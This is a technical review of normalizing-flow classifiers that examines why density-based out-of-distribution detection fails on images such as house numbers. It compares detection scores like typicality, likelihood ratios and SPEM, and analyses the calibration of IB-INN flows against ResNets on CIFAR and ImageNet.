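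This experiment doesn't rule out the account of Kirichenko and colleagues, because noise also stops the coupling blocks predicting pixels from their neighbours. The two explanations complement each other, since entropy explains why house numbers have an advantage and the coupling blocks explain why the penalty for unfamiliarity is too small to cancel it.

### Would a perfect density model do better?

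Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem would persist even if the model were exactly right. Whether an object is unusual shouldn't depend on how we record it, so they propose that, with unlimited data and capacity, an invertible change of coordinates should not alter which inputs count as anomalies. Density thresholds violate this principle because they compare different images, and the change of coordinates can scale the density of each image by a different factor. Classification satisfies it because it compares classes for the same image, so the factor cancels, as the flow's own determinant does.

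One dimension is enough to see this. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so that values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. Now record u = F(x) instead, where F(x) is the probability of a value below x. The slope of F is p(x), and the change-of-variables formula divides the old density by this slope:

density of u = p(x) / p(x) = 1

In the new coordinate, every value has the same density, and there is nothing left to threshold. This works for any density that is positive throughout its range. In the example, u = x². Recording x³ instead goes further and reverses the original order:

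| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.67 | 0.74 |

All three rows describe the same two events, with the same probabilities and no estimation error. A threshold of 1 flags the first point if we record x, but the second if we record x³.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-encoding a single coordinate of an image, out of thousands, can give every point almost any density, as long as the chosen densities vary continuously and stay above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Their construction maps the data to a uniform distribution on a cube, rotates a small region so that the two points change places, and maps everything back. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays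 uniform. A flow whose latent space is perfectly Gaussian may therefore still put outlier images near the centre.

Le Lan and Dinh argue against treating pixels as a natural choice of coordinates, because camera settings, image processing and downsampling already shape the pixel values, and distances between those values rarely match differences in meaning. They also construct a failure in ordinary pixel space, where nobody has chosen the coordinates to fool a detector. Most of their pixels are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. To the eye, the white pixels are the anomalies. But the near-black values spread over a volume a thousand times larger than the white ones, so the two groups have the same density, and a perfect density model flags only the grey pixels.

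The theorems show that a correct density guarantees nothing about detecting unfamiliar images, but they don't show that densities in pixel space must fail at it. They also don't explain why house numbers in particular score so well under a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

### Or is the fitted density wrong?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the paradox to errors in the fitted model, although Kim and Yoon cite it for the opposite view, that the paradox can arise under a perfect model. The paper questions the typical-set hypothesis, which *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) had proposed as an explanation. According to this hypothesis, normal images don't have to lie where the density is highest. For example,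 the log density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is about 2,200 bits higher at the centre than at a typical sample, but almost all samples lie about 55 units away because the region around the centre has so little volume. House numbers might occupy a similar region of high density and tiny volume. This would fit an observation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) that models generate only images resembling their training data, even when they rate simpler outside images higher.

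The case for misestimation depends largely on whether house numbers could occur in the training distribution. According to Le Lan and Dinh, concurrent work also blames misestimation because it assumes that normal images and outliers never overlap. Under this assumption, the true density of every outlier is zero, so any flow that gives house numbers a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh object that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive everywhere.

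That objection is formally correct but barely affects the case of house numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and an image of a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by ten levels in every pixel value. Its density is then about 220,000 bits lower than the photograph's, far more than the 4,300 bits per image that simplicity adds.

If one in a billion images from the source of CIFAR-10 were a house number like those in SVHN, the KL term for house numbers under a perfect model would be at most 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. The simplicity of house numbers would easily outweigh this, so even a perfect model would show the paradox. The disagreement is therefore about whether such images are impossible or just extremely rare, and CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs are too few to settle that.

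Some evidence can still distinguish between the accounts. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with narrow subnetworks, flows that gave clothing images the same likelihood gave digits very different likelihoods. The digit likelihoods can't all be correct, so at least some of these flows misestimate densities away from their training data. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that such errors can't be detected from the training likelihood, because for any fitted density, there is another that has the same value on every training image and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of outliers.

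A cleaner test would use artificial data with a known density and compare the fitted density with the true one at the outliers. If the true density is low there and the fitted one is high, the model is wrong. If both are high, the problem is using density as the score. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports evidence for both explanations. Some deep models could not estimate densities accurately at unfamiliar inputs, even when they happened to distinguish the outliers. But the paradox also appeared in models that weren't deep, so it doesn't require the particular biases of neural networks.

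Another test is to keep improving the model. If misestimation is the cause, the flow should stop rating house numbers as more probable than familiar images as it gets closer to the true distribution. Under the other explanations, it could continue to do so. The training curves of Nalisnick and colleagues show no sign of a reversal, but they follow one modest flow on one data set, so they are weak evidence of what would happen as a flow approached the true distribution.

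Both sides agree that a detector needs assumptions about where outliers come from. Zhang and colleagues prove that without them, no method can guarantee results better than chance. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating the assumptions explicitly, for example by dividing the density by that of a background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

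## Which detection scores work, and does learning the classes help?

Low density doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar images, so researchers have tried other scores. Most of them fix detection of the house-number images but make it worse for some other pair of data sets. Training the flow to classify doesn't help on average either. In the IB-INN experiments, detection mostly got worse as training put more weight on classification. The strongest results so far depend on features learned by an ordinary classifier.

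### Flagging densities that are too high

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags an image if its density is unusually low or unusually high. For a single image, the score is the distance from the average log-density of the training images:

score(x) = | log p(x) − average of log p over the training images |

A higher score means an input is more suspicious. Images of house numbers score high under a flow trained on CIFAR-10 because the flow assigns them densities far above the average for its training images.

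The test can also be applied to a whole batch, using the batch's average log-density. Averaging over 25 independent images cuts the standard deviation to a fifth of that for a single image, so the test can detect smaller shifts. But users of a classifier have to decide whether to trust each prediction, and a batch may mix familiar and unfamiliar images. Both IB-INN studies apply the test to single images.

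A variant computes the score in latent space. Almost all samples from a D-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about √D from its centre, so the score is |√D − ‖z‖|, where z is the input's latent vector. This score leaves out the Jacobian determinant.

Mackowiak and colleagues found that the distribution of log-densities of ImageNet training images is highly asymmetrical. If the long tail is on the low side, a test with thresholds at equal distances from the mean might cut off 9% of training images below and only 1% above. Their two-tailed quantile test instead cuts off the same share at each end, so for a false-alarm rate of 10% it places the thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles. They measured only minor differences in performance between the two tests.

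A two-sided test also fails when unfamiliar images have densities close to the average. They then look more typical than most normal images, and the ROC-AUC falls below 50%.

### Subtracting what any image would score

Another approach compares the flow's density with that of a background model. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Ren and co-authors (2019) that background statistics often dominate the likelihood, at the expense of the features that define a class. Ren and co-authors therefore subtract the log-density under a second model:

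score(x) = −[log p(x) − log p_background(x)]

In the version Kim and Yoon tested, the second model has the same settings as the main model but trains on images with pixels randomly changed with a probability of 0.2. These changes damage the shapes of objects more than general properties such as large areas of similar colour. If smooth areas raise an image's log-density by 3,000 bits under both models, and a familiar shape adds 50 bits under the main model only, the subtraction removes the 3,000 bits and keeps the 50.

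Serrà and co-authors, in their 2019 paper on input complexity, subtract the size of the compressed image instead:

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits. This targets the entropy term in the average score, which makes simple images look probable. With a perfect compressor, L(x) would average to the entropy of the data, and only the penalty for unfamiliarity would be left. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, that would be about 0.33 bits per dimension for house numbers and about zero for CIFAR-10 images. Real compressors such as PNG only approximate the entropy.

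Kim and Yoon compared these scores using ResFlow, a residual flow. They also included a method that fits a Gaussian mixture to two statistics, the latent log-density and the PNG length, and flags unusual combinations. The table shows ROC-AUC in percent for four of their ten pairs, with the training data named first. The last column gives each score's worst result across all ten.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | Faces / CIFAR-10 | Digits / clothing | Worst of ten |
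|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 2.6 | 63.5 | 58.2 | 97.9 | 1.6 |
| Typicality of the density | 88.7 | 36.3 | 60.8 | 96.9 | 36.3 |
| Typicality in latent space | 93.4 | 37.8 | 59.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 70.2 | 18.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| PNG size subtracted | 79.4 | 62.5 | 57.4 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Mixture of statistics | 89.2 | 40.5 | 68.5 | 99.2 | 40.5 |

Every correction fixes the failure on house numbers, but each one scores below 50% on at least one other pair. The typicality test scores below 50% on faces, so their densities under the CIFAR-10 flow must be closer to the average than those of many CIFAR-10 images. The PNG correction scores below 50% when the flow is trained on digits and tested on clothing. Clothing is easy to detect by density alone because it is more complex than digits, but subtracting the file size removes this advantage.

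Choosing the right score for each pair requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar images will appear. These results also come from a single implementation of each method, and a different background model might change the likelihood-ratio row considerably.

### Scoring one part of the input

All these scores cover the entire input. If one sound takes up 5% of a recording's coordinates and adds an extra bit for each, the score for the whole recording rises by only 0.05 bits per dimension. Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to score only the relevant coordinates in a continuous flow and use the others as context.

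A continuous flow moves a point x(t) from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1 with a learned velocity. Its log-density is

log p(x(1)) = log p(x(0)) − ∫ Tr J(t) dt

J(t) is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to the coordinates, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. A positive trace means nearby points are spreading out, which lowers the density. The integral replaces the log-determinant used in a coupling flow.

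Cao and colleagues first compute the path with the full model, so the context still influences every coordinate. For scoring, they set the velocity of all coordinates outside the chosen part to zero, which leaves only the chosen part's diagonal entries in the trace. With two coordinates and diagonal entries of 3 and −1, the full trace is 2, but the trace for the first coordinate alone is 3.

Computing all the diagonal entries would be slow, so they estimate the trace from random vectors ε. On average, εᵀJε equals the trace, and fewer than ten random vectors are enough for the estimate. Setting entries of ε to zero leaves out the corresponding coordinates.

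The result is an unnormalised density of the chosen part given the rest, because the normalising factor is intractable. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by using a likelihood ratio, and they derive further warning signals from the velocity along the path. They report that these signals work better than likelihood-based scores for finding mispronounced sounds in real speech. They suggest the same idea could find local abnormalities in medical images, but they tested it only on speech.

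### What the IB-INN detects on CIFAR-10

For their detection experiments, Ardizzone and colleagues used the single-image typicality test and four kinds of unfamiliar image:

- **Colour rotation.** CIFAR-10 images after a random rotation of their colours by 54° in red-green-blue space.
- **Drawings.** Hand-drawn sketches from the QuickDraw data set, restricted to the CIFAR-10 classes and randomly coloured.
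- **Noise.** CIFAR-10 images with a small amount of uniform noise.
- **ImageNet.** Photographs from the ImageNet validation set, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

Their ROC-AUC values, in percent, are:

| Training | Colour rotation | Drawings | Noise | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density loss only (γ = 0) | 70.68 | 85.74 | 91.14 | 55.82 | 74.51 |
| Class-conditional maximum likelihood | 70.65 | 83.31 | 90.97 | 55.76 | 73.92 |
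| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 78.80 | 67.30 | 77.19 | 54.59 | 68.76 |
| Classification loss only (γ → ∞) | 57.04 | 90.29 | 50.24 | 54.40 | 61.25 |

The averages are geometric means. The ordinary mean is 75.8 for the density loss and 69.5 for the IB-INN, so the choice of average doesn't affect the comparison.

Training the flow to classify improved detection only for rotated colours, by 8 points, and worsened it by 18 points on drawings and 14 on noise. Ardizzone and colleagues say the IB-INN and the standard generative classifiers are comparable at detection, but differences of this size matter in practice.

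Detection of drawings is good with no classification loss, much worse at γ = 1, and best when the flow is trained with only the classification loss, even though that flow is useless as a density model. A flow can evidently assign images the wrong absolute densities and still give one kind of outlier distinctive values. When Ardizzone and colleagues varied γ between 0.02 and 50, they found no clear overall trend, because the effect depended on the type of outlier.

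None of the flows does much better than guessing on shrunken ImageNet photographs. This is the most realistic of the four tests, since the images have similar statistics to CIFAR-10 and a deployed classifier would often receive photographs of other objects. But ImageNet also contains cats, dogs, birds and trucks, which a detector is right to accept, so the test does not cleanly measure how well the flows detect unfamiliar content.

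The four sets also leave out house numbers, the best-known case where plain flows fail, so these experiments can't show whether the information-bottleneck loss reduces the likelihood paradox.

Comparing an image with each class separately hardly changes the detection score. With ten equally common classes, p(x) is the average of the ten class likelihoods, so it is at most equal to the highest one and at least a tenth of it. On a logarithmic scale, the two differ by at most 3.3 bits, while log-densities vary by hundreds of bits or more from one normal image to the next. Replacing p(x) with the likelihood under the predicted class would therefore leave the ranking almost unchanged. Labels can improve this kind of detection only if they change how the flow models the images, and at γ = 1 this change made detection worse overall.

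### What it detects on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues tested detection on damaged ImageNet photographs. They used 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and compared flows with different classification weights. Some of the ROC-AUC values, in percent, are:

| Corruption | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 16 | Classification only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.9 | 94.8 | 83.7 | 39.5 |
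| Fog | 94.8 | 96.5 | 80.2 | 36.1 |
| Changed contrast | 96.7 | 95.2 | 66.3 | 48.5 |
| Defocus blur | 95.7 | 87.8 | 46.7 | 42.8 |
| Motion blur | 88.3 | 81.3 | 63.5 | 46.3 |
| Pixelation | 63.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 65.5 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| JPEG compression | 66.2 | 51.2 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| Changed brightness | 44.7 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 44.3 |
| Frost | 43.1 | 43.2 | 52.0 | 38.9 |
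| Snow | 38.1 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| **Average of all 15** | **77.5** | **73.6** | **62.4** | **44.2** |

At β = 2, the flow detects noise, fog and altered contrast very well. All three change how predictable a pixel is from its neighbours, which strongly affects the density a flow assigns to an image. Brightness can change with little effect on that predictability, and the test does slightly worse than guessing on brightness changes.

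The result for snow is stranger, with a ROC-AUC of 30.9%. The quantile test gives each image a p-value, which is the share of training images with a density at least as extreme. Normal images should average about 0.5. The ROC-AUC implies that snowy images average about 0.69, so their densities are more typical than those of clean photographs. Perhaps the flakes add detail while the whitening removes some, and the two effects roughly cancel. Moving the thresholds can't fix this, because the densities of snowy images lie in the middle of the normal range.

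Detection falls steadily as β rises, except for the average of 67.9% that Mackowiak and colleagues report at β = 1. That average is probably a mistake. The 15 values in the same row average 75.6%, which fits the trend, and the individual values are close to those at β = 0 and β = 2. The averages for all other settings are correct. The conference version of the paper has the same row with the same average.

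The correction also affects the choice of model. Mackowiak and colleagues consider the flow with β = 2 the most robust classifier because it detects many corruptions and still classifies reasonably well. On the printed averages, it beats the β = 1 flow in both detection and accuracy. On the corrected averages, its detection score is 2 points lower and its accuracy 4.4 points higher, which is still a sensible trade.

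All the images in the experiment still show ImageNet objects, so it measures how well a flow detects damage to an image. A flow might do much worse on clean photographs of unfamiliar objects. Neither IB-INN study reports a detection score for its ResNet, though a ResNet's confidence in its top class could have served as a simple detector. The two studies therefore don't show that a flow classifier detects unfamiliar images better than an ordinary one.

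### Borrowing features from a classifier

If a flow trained on pixels assigns higher likelihood to smooth images whatever they show, one remedy is to train it on features from a pretrained classifier instead. This worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues, but such flows may be difficult to train. In *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) trained a flow on image features, and training collapsed after about 50 passes through the data. They tried many learning rates, but lower ones only delayed the collapse.

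Kim and Yoon keep the flow on pixels and use pretrained features to decide how much noise to add to each image. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), works as follows:

1. Train a flow on the normal images.
2. Store the features of all normal training images, taken from a ResNet-152 that was already an ImageNet classifier.
3. For a new image, find the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and any stored ones. A value of 1 means that the features point in the same direction.
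4. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of (1 − λ) × α to the image, where α is 0.4.
5. Compute the flow's log-density of the noisy image, and flag the image if this is low.

The noise raises the entropy of unfamiliar images, which would otherwise get higher likelihoods because they are simpler. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.12. Tripling the standard deviation raises the entropy of the noise by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per pixel value. This could cancel the advantage that house numbers have under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which is about 1.1 bits.

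Kim and Yoon also prove lower bounds on how far the noise separates the average log-densities of familiar and unfamiliar images. The bounds leave out the penalty for unfamiliarity because calculating it requires knowing the unfamiliar images.

Across their ten pairs, SPEM's lowest ROC-AUC was 92.1%, far better than the worst results of the other flow-based scores. However, those scores don't use a network trained on ImageNet, and the similarity λ turns out to be an excellent detector by itself:

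| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-100 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | Clothing / digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 2.6 | 2.8 | 63.5 | 88.0 |
| SPEM | 99.2 | 93.6 | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Noise without the image | 99.4 | 94.6 | 98.8 | 94.4 |
| Similarity alone | 99.5 | 95.3 | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 97.1 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 94.5 |

For the row "noise without the image", Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow pure noise with a standard deviation of (1 − λ) × 0.1. This did better than SPEM on all four pairs in the table, which they take as evidence that entropy matters more than content for the likelihood. That is a fair conclusion about flows, but the result also shows how little the flow contributes to detection here. The noise contains no information about the image except its similarity λ, so the flow is scoring λ indirectly. Across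 the ten pairs, this variant never beats λ alone, and SPEM beats λ alone only once, by 0.03 points.

Kim and Yoon argue that SPEM can improve on similarity when similarity is a weak signal, though they don't claim that it does so in general. To test this, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a ROC-AUC of about 76%. For a flow trained on house numbers, SPEM raised this to between 78% and 82% across three dataset pairs. The flow contributes something in this test, but the added noise hides most of what it could detect, since its density alone scores at least 99.5% on the same pairs.

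A test on corrupted digits shows more clearly where SPEM is useful. SPEM scored above 96% on 11 of 15 corruptions, including fog, blur and several kinds of noise. Rotating, shifting, shearing or rescaling a digit hardly changes the entropy of the image, and on these corruptions SPEM reached only 62% to 77%, about the same as similarity alone or slightly worse.

An earlier design also leaves the decision to a component outside the flow. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, multiply the scale and shift in every coupling block by a switch c, which is 1 for familiar images and 0 for unfamiliar ones:

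y₂ = x₂ × exp(c × s(x₁)) + c × t(x₁)

With c = 0, every block copies its input, so the density is a standard Gaussian evaluated at the raw pixel values. With c = 1, the flow works normally, and in their implementation the log-determinant is never negative.

A statistical test sets the switch. It measures how much the encoded test images differ from encoded training images, then shuffles images between the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is larger. If that happens in fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles, c becomes 0. The formula needs at least two test images.

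Kumar and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection. But the test classifies the images as familiar or unfamiliar before the flow computes any density, so good results reflect the test more than the flow.

### Comparing flows with ordinary classifiers

The detectors based on similarity and nearest neighbours need only an ordinary classifier's features and a store of familiar examples, not a density model. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, the nearest-neighbour detector scored at least 86.7% on all ten pairs, while the flow's density scored as low as 1.6%. Learning classes does seem to help detection here, but the useful features come from a discriminative network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The comparison is uneven because the plain flow was trained only on its own small data set.

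Srivastava and colleagues compared flows with classifier-based detectors on ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 photographs from 200 classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. These images resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the test is closer to real use than telling digits from clothing. The best result, a ROC-AUC of 82.18%, came from ODIN with a ResNet-152. ODIN divides the class scores by a large constant before turning them into probabilities, slightly alters the image to raise the top probability, and flags the image if that probability is still low.

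A Real NVP flow reached a similar score, about 78%, in the same study. However, the flow trained on a smaller version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, while the classifiers trained on the full data set. Part of the flow's score might come from differences in how the two sets of images were prepared. Srivastava and colleagues tuned ODIN's settings using images from ImageNet-O, which gave it an advantage.

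They also tried two of the remedies Kirichenko and colleagues had proposed for flows. Training the flow to assign low likelihood to a sample of outliers reduced the ROC-AUC to 74%, and adding cyclic masks reduced it further, to 70%. Remedies that work for faces and house numbers may therefore fail when familiar and unfamiliar photographs look alike.

A fair ranking would need the same training data, image size and outliers for every method. OpenOOD, a shared benchmark first released in 2022, provides such a protocol, but both IB-INN papers predate it. So no one has yet measured whether an IB-INN lags behind a good feature-based detector, or by how much.

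## Are their confidence levels and explanations more trustworthy?

A flow classifier's class probabilities are useful only if they match how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, the IB-INN's probabilities match its accuracy much more closely than a ResNet's do. The advantage is smaller on ImageNet, and neither IB-INN study applied the standard correction for overconfidence to the ResNet. The flow's built-in explanations of its decisions follow exactly from its mathematics, but this doesn't guarantee that they show which parts of an image mattered.

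### Three measures of calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. To check this, one sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and compares the confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are correct. Ardizzone and colleagues sort the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, so each CIFAR-10 image contributes ten. They then combine the gaps in three ways:

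- **Expected calibration error** weights each bin's gap by the number of probabilities in the bin.
- **Maximum calibration error** is the largest gap in any bin.
- **Integrated calibration error** weights each gap by the width of the bin.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and we sort its 10,000 probabilities into three bins:

| Bin | Probabilities in it | Average confidence | Actually correct | Gap in points |
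|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 8,900 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1 |
| 10–90% | 200 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 90–100% | 900 | 98% | 93% | 5 |

The expected error is 0.89 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 + 0.09 × 5, or about 1.7%. The maximum error is 20%. The integrated error is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 5, or 16.6%. The middle bin is badly wrong, but it contains only 2% of the probabilities, so it hardly affects the expected error.

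### Results on CIFAR

The same thing happens with the real models. These are the three errors on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Model | Expected | Maximum | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 0.54 | 3.25 | 1.13 |
| Flow, classification loss only | 0.81 | 13.94 | 5.57 |
| Flow, class-conditional maximum likelihood | 4.17 | 30.58 | 15.70 |
| The same, with class means fixed on a sphere | 7.13 | 70.63 | 30.11 |
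| Invertible softmax network | 0.79 | 16.68 | 5.54 |
| ResNet with variational bottleneck | 0.81 | 26.56 | 13.75 |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 29.29 | 10.92 |

The IB-INN is only modestly better than the ResNet on the first measure, but nine or ten times better on the other two. Most class probabilities are correctly close to zero, and these dominate the expected error. The ResNet's worst bin is off by 29 points, but its expected error is only 0.76%, so that bin can contain at most 2.6% of the probabilities. These few are often the ones that matter, because users most need a reliable probability when the classifier is unsure.

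The maximum error is also the noisiest of the three measures, because it depends on a single bin. In a bin of 20 predictions with a true success rate of 50%, chance alone typically shifts the observed rate by 11 points. The integrated error is more convincing because it covers the whole range of confidence, and it favours the IB-INN just as strongly.

Part of the improvement doesn't depend on modelling images, since the invertible softmax network has no density model and its integrated error is still half the ResNet's. Adding the density loss cuts the error to a fifth of that of the flow trained only to classify. Invertibility doesn't help on CIFAR-100, where the integrated error is 11.09% for the invertible softmax network and 10.16% for the ResNet. The IB-INN at γ = 0.1 still does better, at 4.28%.

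The plain generative classifier does worse than the ResNet on all three measures. This contradicts the common expectation that modelling p(image | class) gives trustworthy probabilities. Ardizzone and colleagues suspect that the classifier's predictions are too noisy and inaccurate for any benefit to show. Small errors also add up over many dimensions. If a model misjudges the likelihood ratio of two classes by 0.01 bits per dimension, the error over 3,072 dimensions totals 31 bits, enough to turn even odds into odds of nearly two billion to one.

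The same problem occurs in much simpler generative classifiers. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) reports simulations in which all methods had almost the same accuracy but differed in calibration. On exponentially distributed data, a classifier that fitted a Gaussian to each class had an expected calibration error of 12.2%, compared with 2.4% for one that used the correct distribution family. More data would not remove this gap. A generative classifier's probabilities are therefore only as good as its density model, at least where that model affects the comparison between classes.

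### The missing correction

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a constant T, fitted on held-out images, before turning them into probabilities. If the log-odds between two classes are 10, the favoured class has a probability of 99.995%. With T = 4, the log-odds fall to 2.5 and the probability to 92%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

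Izmailov and colleagues cite Guo and co-authors' (2017) finding that modern networks are highly overconfident but that temperature scaling easily recalibrates them. Rescaling the variance of FlowGMM's Gaussians is equivalent to temperature scaling. The log-odds are differences of squared distances divided by twice the variance, so multiplying the variance by T divides the log-odds by T.

Neither IB-INN study tried temperature scaling on any model. Ardizzone and colleagues trained all their models with label smoothing, which also discourages extreme confidence, so their ResNet had some protection. But their comparison doesn't show whether a ResNet with a fitted temperature would still be worse calibrated than the IB-INN. If it wouldn't be, the ResNet with temperature scaling would be preferable, since it is simpler and more accurate.

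The choice of measure matters too. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned expected error is biased, usually upwards, and depends on the number of bins. It instead fits a function that recalibrates the model's outputs as well as possible, then measures how much this reduces the loss. Applying such a measure to the IB-INN and the ResNet would show how much of each model's error recalibration could remove.

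### Overconfidence on ImageNet

With a thousand classes, the expected calibration error is no longer informative. Mackowiak and colleagues found values of 0.16% or 0.17% for every flow and for the ResNet. They explain that about 990 classes typically get a probability below 0.1%, so these very low probabilities have about a hundred times the weight of the rest.

The calculation method probably adds to the problem. The formula in the CIFAR study, to which Mackowiak and colleagues refer, uses the centre of each bin as its confidence instead of the average of the probabilities in it. With averages, a ResNet that was right 77.4% of the time and always 100% confident would have an expected error of only 0.045%. The reported 0.17% must therefore come mostly from the distance between the centre of the lowest bin and the tiny probabilities inside it. The CIFAR-100 figures seem to have the same problem,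 since the ResNet's 0.65% is above the 0.59% that constant 100% confidence would give.

The overconfidence error avoids this by using only predictions with at least 99.7% confidence. At most 0.3% of these should be wrong, and the overconfidence error is their actual error rate divided by this limit. A value of 1 or less is acceptable.

| Model | Overconfidence error | Error rate at 99.7% confidence or more | Maximum calibration error |
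|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 3.87 | 1.2% | 5.54% |
| Flow, β = 2 | 4.13 | 1.2% | 3.13% |
| Flow, β = 8 | 4.73 | 1.4% | 4.57% |
| Flow, β = 16 | 4.15 | 1.2% | 5.50% |
| Flow, classification loss only | 5.12 | 1.5% | 5.10% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.75 | 2.0% | 7.72% |

All the flows are less overconfident than the ResNet, but even the best one is wrong almost four times as often as its confidence implies. The maximum calibration error shows no clear trend with β. The ResNet's is 1.4 times that of the β = 1 flow, whereas on CIFAR-10 it was nine times that of the IB-INN.

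More than half of the improvement in overconfidence, 1.63 of 2.88, already appears in the flow trained only to classify. Mackowiak and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the latent space, where similar classes overlap, so decisions between them have to be uncertain. Label smoothing is another possible cause, since they list it as an addition to the flow's training but don't mention it for the ResNet. It trains the flow towards a probability of about 95% for the correct class, which discourages predictions above 99.7%. A ResNet trained with the same smoothing would show how much of the difference this explains.

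### Calibration in other generative classifiers

More recent work doesn't show a general advantage for generative classifiers. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of text classifier from scratch in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*. On movie reviews with five grades of sentiment, the discriminative model was well calibrated regardless of the amount of training data. A masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words, matched it only with plenty of data. Larger models were no better calibrated than small ones, and sometimes worse. These results are for text and may not apply to images.

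*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports better calibration from training an ordinary ResNet with a new loss. In small-data tests, the new loss gave the lowest expected calibration error in five of six settings. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images, where a model trained with another loss was slightly better calibrated but more than a percentage point less accurate. The tests left out temperature scaling because there were too few images for a validation set large enough to fit it. Still, the result suggests that changing the loss can improve calibration without an invertible network.

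*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) tests medical image classifiers based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The classifier adds noise to an image many times and each time votes for the label that helps most in restoring it. Disagreement among the votes indicates uncertainty. Removing the 45% most uncertain cases raised one model's accuracy from 94.8% to 100% on skin lesions and from 85% to 95% on chest X-rays.

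This shows that the uncertainty ranks cases usefully, which is a weaker property than calibration. A classifier that gave 99% confidence to its easy cases and 98% to its hard ones could pass the same test, even if it got half the hard ones wrong.

### Uncertainty about unfamiliar images

Ideally, a classifier would also become less certain when given inputs unlike its training data. The entropy of its class probabilities measures this uncertainty. It is zero if one class gets all the probability and highest if all classes get the same. Ardizzone and colleagues report how much the average entropy rises from normal test images to unfamiliar ones. Taking the difference partly corrects for less accurate models, which tend to be less certain about everything.

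| Model | Colour rotation | Drawings | Noise | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: IB-INN, γ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10: maximum likelihood | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100: IB-INN, γ = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100: classification loss only | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
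| CIFAR-100: ResNet | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

On CIFAR-10, entropy rises twice as much for the IB-INN as for the ResNet. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet has the largest average rise, mainly because of the drawings. Ardizzone and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from small differences, since a model's accuracy and calibration also affect the result.

A larger rise isn't always better, either, because the slightly noisy images still show the same objects, and a classifier that recognises them correctly needn't become less confident. Of the four sets, only the ImageNet photographs contain many new kinds of object. On those photographs, the IB-INN is well ahead in the CIFAR-10 tests and slightly behind in the CIFAR-100 tests.

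On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the differences are small. Mackowiak and colleagues measured a rise of 1.51 for the ResNet, 1.58 for the flow trained only to classify, and between 1.62 and 1.81 for the other flows.

Entropy isn't a reliable way to detect unfamiliar images with a flow of this kind, because the flow can assign a near-certain label to an image far outside all the classes.

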